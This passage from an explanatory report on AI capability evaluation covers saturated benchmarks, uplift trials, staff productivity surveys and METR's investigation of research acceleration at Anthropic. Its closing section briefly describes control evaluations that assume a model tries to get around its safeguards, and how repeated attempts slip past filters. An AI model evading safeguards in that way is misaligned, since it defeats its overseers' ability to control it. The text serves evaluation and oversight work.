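The rule about faulty tasks could have taken effect much earlier. OpenAI chose the tasks for its audit by looking at o3's failures. o3 was already public in April 2025, and the tasks had not changed since before then. An audit that spring would probably have found most of the same faults, ten months before OpenAI told developers to stop relying on the benchmark.

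OpenAI later had to withdraw its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro too, so a retirement plan should include checking the replacement and then running new models on both suites for a time. Evaluators can use the overlapping results to join the two scales, and they can find faults in the new suite before anyone depends on it.

A suite retired for one purpose can still serve others. METR's notice in May 2026 applied only to measurements above 16 hours, so the suite could still measure weaker models. Evaluators can also use a retired test to check that a new harness works, or to see whether a small, cheap model has caught up with last year's best. They should leave the old scores online with the reason for retirement next to them, so that anyone citing a near-perfect result knows the test had reached its limit.

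If evaluators retire a suite before a replacement is ready, a developer that was using the suite to rule out a danger should record that it can no longer do so with this kind of test. The last model's failures on the retired suite are not evidence about the next model.

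## What to use when no practical task is hard enough

A developer whose hardest evaluation suite has become too easy still has to decide whether to release its next model. Early in 2026, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity predicted that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the best models.

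The prediction is based on how much hard tests cost, how long they take to build and how fast AI is progressing. GPQA's cost of around $100,000 shocked many academics in 2024, and timing people on a set of 32-hour tasks would now cost over $1 million. METR took about ten months to release its latest set of longer tasks. If time horizons double every four months, they grow almost sixfold in ten months. A team that starts building when the best model can do 40-hour tasks would therefore finish when models can do tasks of about 230 hours.

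One reply is that harder tests are possible but expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 320 hours could cost over $10 million, which a large developer could afford but few academics could. OpenAI reports that in October a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of AI agents a day, at list prices. About 22 such researchers would use $10 million worth in a month. The time needed to build a test is harder to cut, because spending more doesn't let a person finish an eight-week task in one week.

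Evaluators can also use unsolved problems, which require no answer key or human completion times. But no obvious danger depends on proving Erdős's conjectures, so a model's failure to prove them rules out very little. Real work that somebody needs anyway, such as finding flaws in a company's own well-protected software, may be more useful. Evaluators wouldn't have to invent a task, and success would matter in its own right.

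The prediction is probably too sweeping, since some dangerous skills may improve slowly. Even if it is right, a new suite released in 2027 could still rule out a dangerous skill. But a developer can't count on having such a suite in time, so it needs to know how much weight to give other kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | Time needed | Whom outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
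| Randomised trial | Whether a model helped a particular group of people | Months | The trial's organisers |
| Staff survey | What the model's heaviest users think it can do | Days | The developer and its staff |
| Expert forecast | What informed people expect | Days to weeks | The forecasters' judgement |
| Records of real work | How often the model succeeds at ordinary jobs | Months of use | The developer's selection and grading |
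| Outside investigation | Whether private evidence supports the developer's claims | Months | The investigators, and anyone who can censor them |

### Trials of how much AI helps people

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model and compare how well the two groups do. This gives more direct evidence about misuse than a benchmark score does, because a person who gets a good answer from a model can still fail at the experiment it describes.

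A trial published in February 2026 tested 153 novices on laboratory biology. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval includes effects ranging from AI cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters to nearly tripling it. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

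The trial used models from mid-2025. By the time its results were published, METR's estimate of the longest time horizon on software tasks had more than tripled since GPT-5. The models' skill at biology may not have grown as fast, but nobody could assume that newer models would help novices as little as the old ones had.

This delay matters much less when a trial finds a danger. If AI had clearly helped novices in 2025, later models would very probably help them too. But to reuse a reassuring result, a developer has to show that its new model is not much better at the relevant skills, which requires a test hard enough that scores can still rise.

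Trials can also get harder to run as people come to depend on AI, because fewer may be willing to work without it. METR's 2025 trial with software developers found no significant gain in productivity. By early 2026 the trial's method had become less reliable, and METR was considering surveys and records of real work instead.

### Staff surveys and forecasts

A developer can survey its staff in a few days, even about a model it hasn't released. Staff may also notice weaknesses that no task in the suite tests for, as Anthropic's staff did when they judged Claude Opus 4.6. But their answers are hard to interpret. When METR (2026) reviewed that survey, it cited its own earlier research on the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

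Anthropic's staff have reported steeply rising gains in productivity:

- In November 2025, heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median gain of 2 times and an average of over 3 times, according to a thread by METR's Hjalmar Wijk that the forum user wunan reposted. Wijk suspected that the figures were inflated. But he also noted that Anthropic's tests of AI research were close to saturation, so the company had little evidence against a dramatic acceleration.
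- For Claude Mythos, the figure was 4 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that AI is as useful as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now. The essay considers a gain that large very unlikely.
- By October 2026, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported about 12 times, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

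The October figure comes partly from informal Slack polls. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

Asking what people would give up for AI may produce more meaningful answers. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents are as good as 100 without them, each person gets about 1.7 times as much done. By the same reasoning, someone whom agents make 12 times as productive should be willing to give up 92% of their team. The two companies' staff and tools differ, but the wording of the questions could also explain much of the gap between 1.7 and 12.

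Outside forecasters have less of a stake in the answer than staff do, but they know less. Even well-informed people can be far off. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that METR's investigators did not expect to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR eventually estimated a speedup of about 2 times.

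Evaluators can improve both methods by asking for probabilities of specific results before they run a test, then comparing those probabilities with the outcomes. Over time, they would learn whose judgement to rely on. Forecasts are still more useful for deciding when to prepare safeguards than for showing that a model doesn't need them.

### Records of real work

Developers can also look at how well models do the jobs that staff give them. This evidence is easy to collect and includes the confusion and interruptions that benchmark designers remove. OpenAI's agents succeed at nearly half of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but the rate varies widely by type of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.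 It also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

People can hide an agent's progress by giving it harder jobs as it improves. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of easy jobs and 20% of hard ones, and staff give it equal numbers of each, so its overall success rate is 50%. The next model succeeds at 90% of easy jobs and 40% of hard ones, so staff trust it more and make four-fifths of its jobs hard. Its overall success rate is still 50%. OpenAI reduces this problem by reporting results for different lengths and kinds of work, but jobs of the same length can also become harder.

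Measures of output have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. The company adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Kwa (2026) argues that standard economic models imply coding agents alone at least doubled what a researcher could achieve, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

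Records like these can show that AI is already speeding up research. They are much weaker evidence that a danger is absent, because staff use a model to get their work done and rarely test the limits of what it can do. They also come too late to inform the decision to let staff use the model.

### Why a model can pass the tests and still fall short at work

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmark time horizons are badly misleading about research work and that the gap between benchmarks and research work is growing. Forecasters use benchmark scores to predict horizons that are already more than 30 times as long as the ones he calculates from OpenAI's and Google's own records.

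He attributes this to benchmark designers favouring tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, which excludes much of the messiness of real jobs. METR has long made a similar distinction between clean tasks, which come with everything the agent needs and a clear test of success, and messy ones, on which agents do worse. A messy task may depend on months of earlier decisions, on colleagues who want different things, or on working out what the problem is.

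The way developers train models probably widens the gap. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. The method is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The tasks that are easiest to benchmark automatically are therefore also the easiest to train on, so models may master them well before the work they are supposed to represent.

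As early as 2018, language models had beaten people on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

A saturated benchmark is therefore not enough to show that a model poses a danger. If the danger involves a year of messy work, evaluators need to see the model do something much closer to that work. But developers can't rule the danger out just because the benchmark is easier than the real work. OpenAI's agents fail at about two-thirds of research tasks that take four to eight hours, yet an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds and may work harder to get the model's best performance.

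Success in some dangerous work is fairly easy to check, as it is on a benchmark. An attacker, for example, can usually tell at once whether a break-in has worked. GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench and then broke into a real, well-protected browser. A saturated test of computer attacks is therefore a more serious warning than a saturated test of laboratory planning, because success in the laboratory also depends on months of physical work.

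### METR's investigation of Anthropic

An outside investigator with deep access can examine surveys, work records and test results together. METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Mowshowitz, METR received scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

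METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The drop to 1.4 fits Naam's point that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

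The choice of analysis matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at twice the old rate. Anthropic would be well past this threshold at 2.9 times the old rate and well short of it at 1.4 times. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase.

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was not yet doubling the speed of the company's research. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in this judgement because its task-based tests were starting to saturate. After seeing the private evidence, METR found that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that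 the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR kept the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even with full access to that evidence, METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret it.

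Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. The safety argument is reasonable, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and readers can't tell which reason led to a given redaction. A government body or a second group of investigators could read the full version and say whether it supports the conclusions, without publishing the details.

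METR's independence matters for the same reason. KSL reports that donations fund METR and that it takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. METR also needs a company's permission to carry out an investigation like this one.

One way to check METR's estimate is to ask how much faster researchers would have to work to produce such an acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, does this in three steps:

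1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Because the speed-up itself is uncertain, she uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't speed up, labour must become more productive by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
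3. Researchers make the easier discoveries first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. By now the gain might need to be about 10 times.

This is close to the 12 times that staff reported, but the match depends on the estimate that progress doubled. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, and algorithms previously accounted for half of it, then algorithms must be improving 1.8 times as fast. Squaring 1.8 gives a labour gain of about 3.2 times.

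Investigations are also slow compared with how quickly models improve. METR's took 11 weeks, and a time horizon that doubles every four months would grow by about 50% over that period. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training two more internal models at around the same time. Investigators permanently based inside a company could keep up better, but outsiders would need to know that those investigators were still independent.

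### What to report at the ceiling

When a model reaches the top of a suite, the evaluator can still report what it has shown. Suppose a model passes nearly everything on a suite that gives reliable results up to 16 hours. The report should include:

- A lower bound with its conditions, such as "at least half of 16-hour software tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt".
- A plain statement that the tests provide no upper bound. "We found no evidence of the capability" would be misleading if no available test could have ruled it out.
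- Any substitute evidence, with the model it came from, its date, who collected it and what they left out.
- The safeguards on which the decision now depends, how well each one did in tests, and what the developer will do if one fails.

The last item often needs the most work, because the developer is now arguing about what the safeguards will prevent instead of what the model can't do. Transformer describes control evaluations, which assume that the model is trying to get around its safeguards. Human testers, often with help from AI, devise strategies the model could use and check whether they work. In early 2025, METR's Lawrence Chan said the field was "not at all" ready to rely on tests of safeguards.

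A single success rate for a safeguard can be misleading. If a filter stops 99% of harmful requests, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The report should therefore state how many attempts the testers made, how long they had, and whether the developer would notice a user who kept trying.

Tests of safeguards also depend on knowing roughly how capable the model is. If it is much better at finding loopholes than the testers, it may find one they missed. A developer who can't put an upper bound on the model's ability should rely more on precautions that don't depend on finding every loophole first, such as limiting who can use the model and keeping it away from systems where a mistake would be catastrophic.
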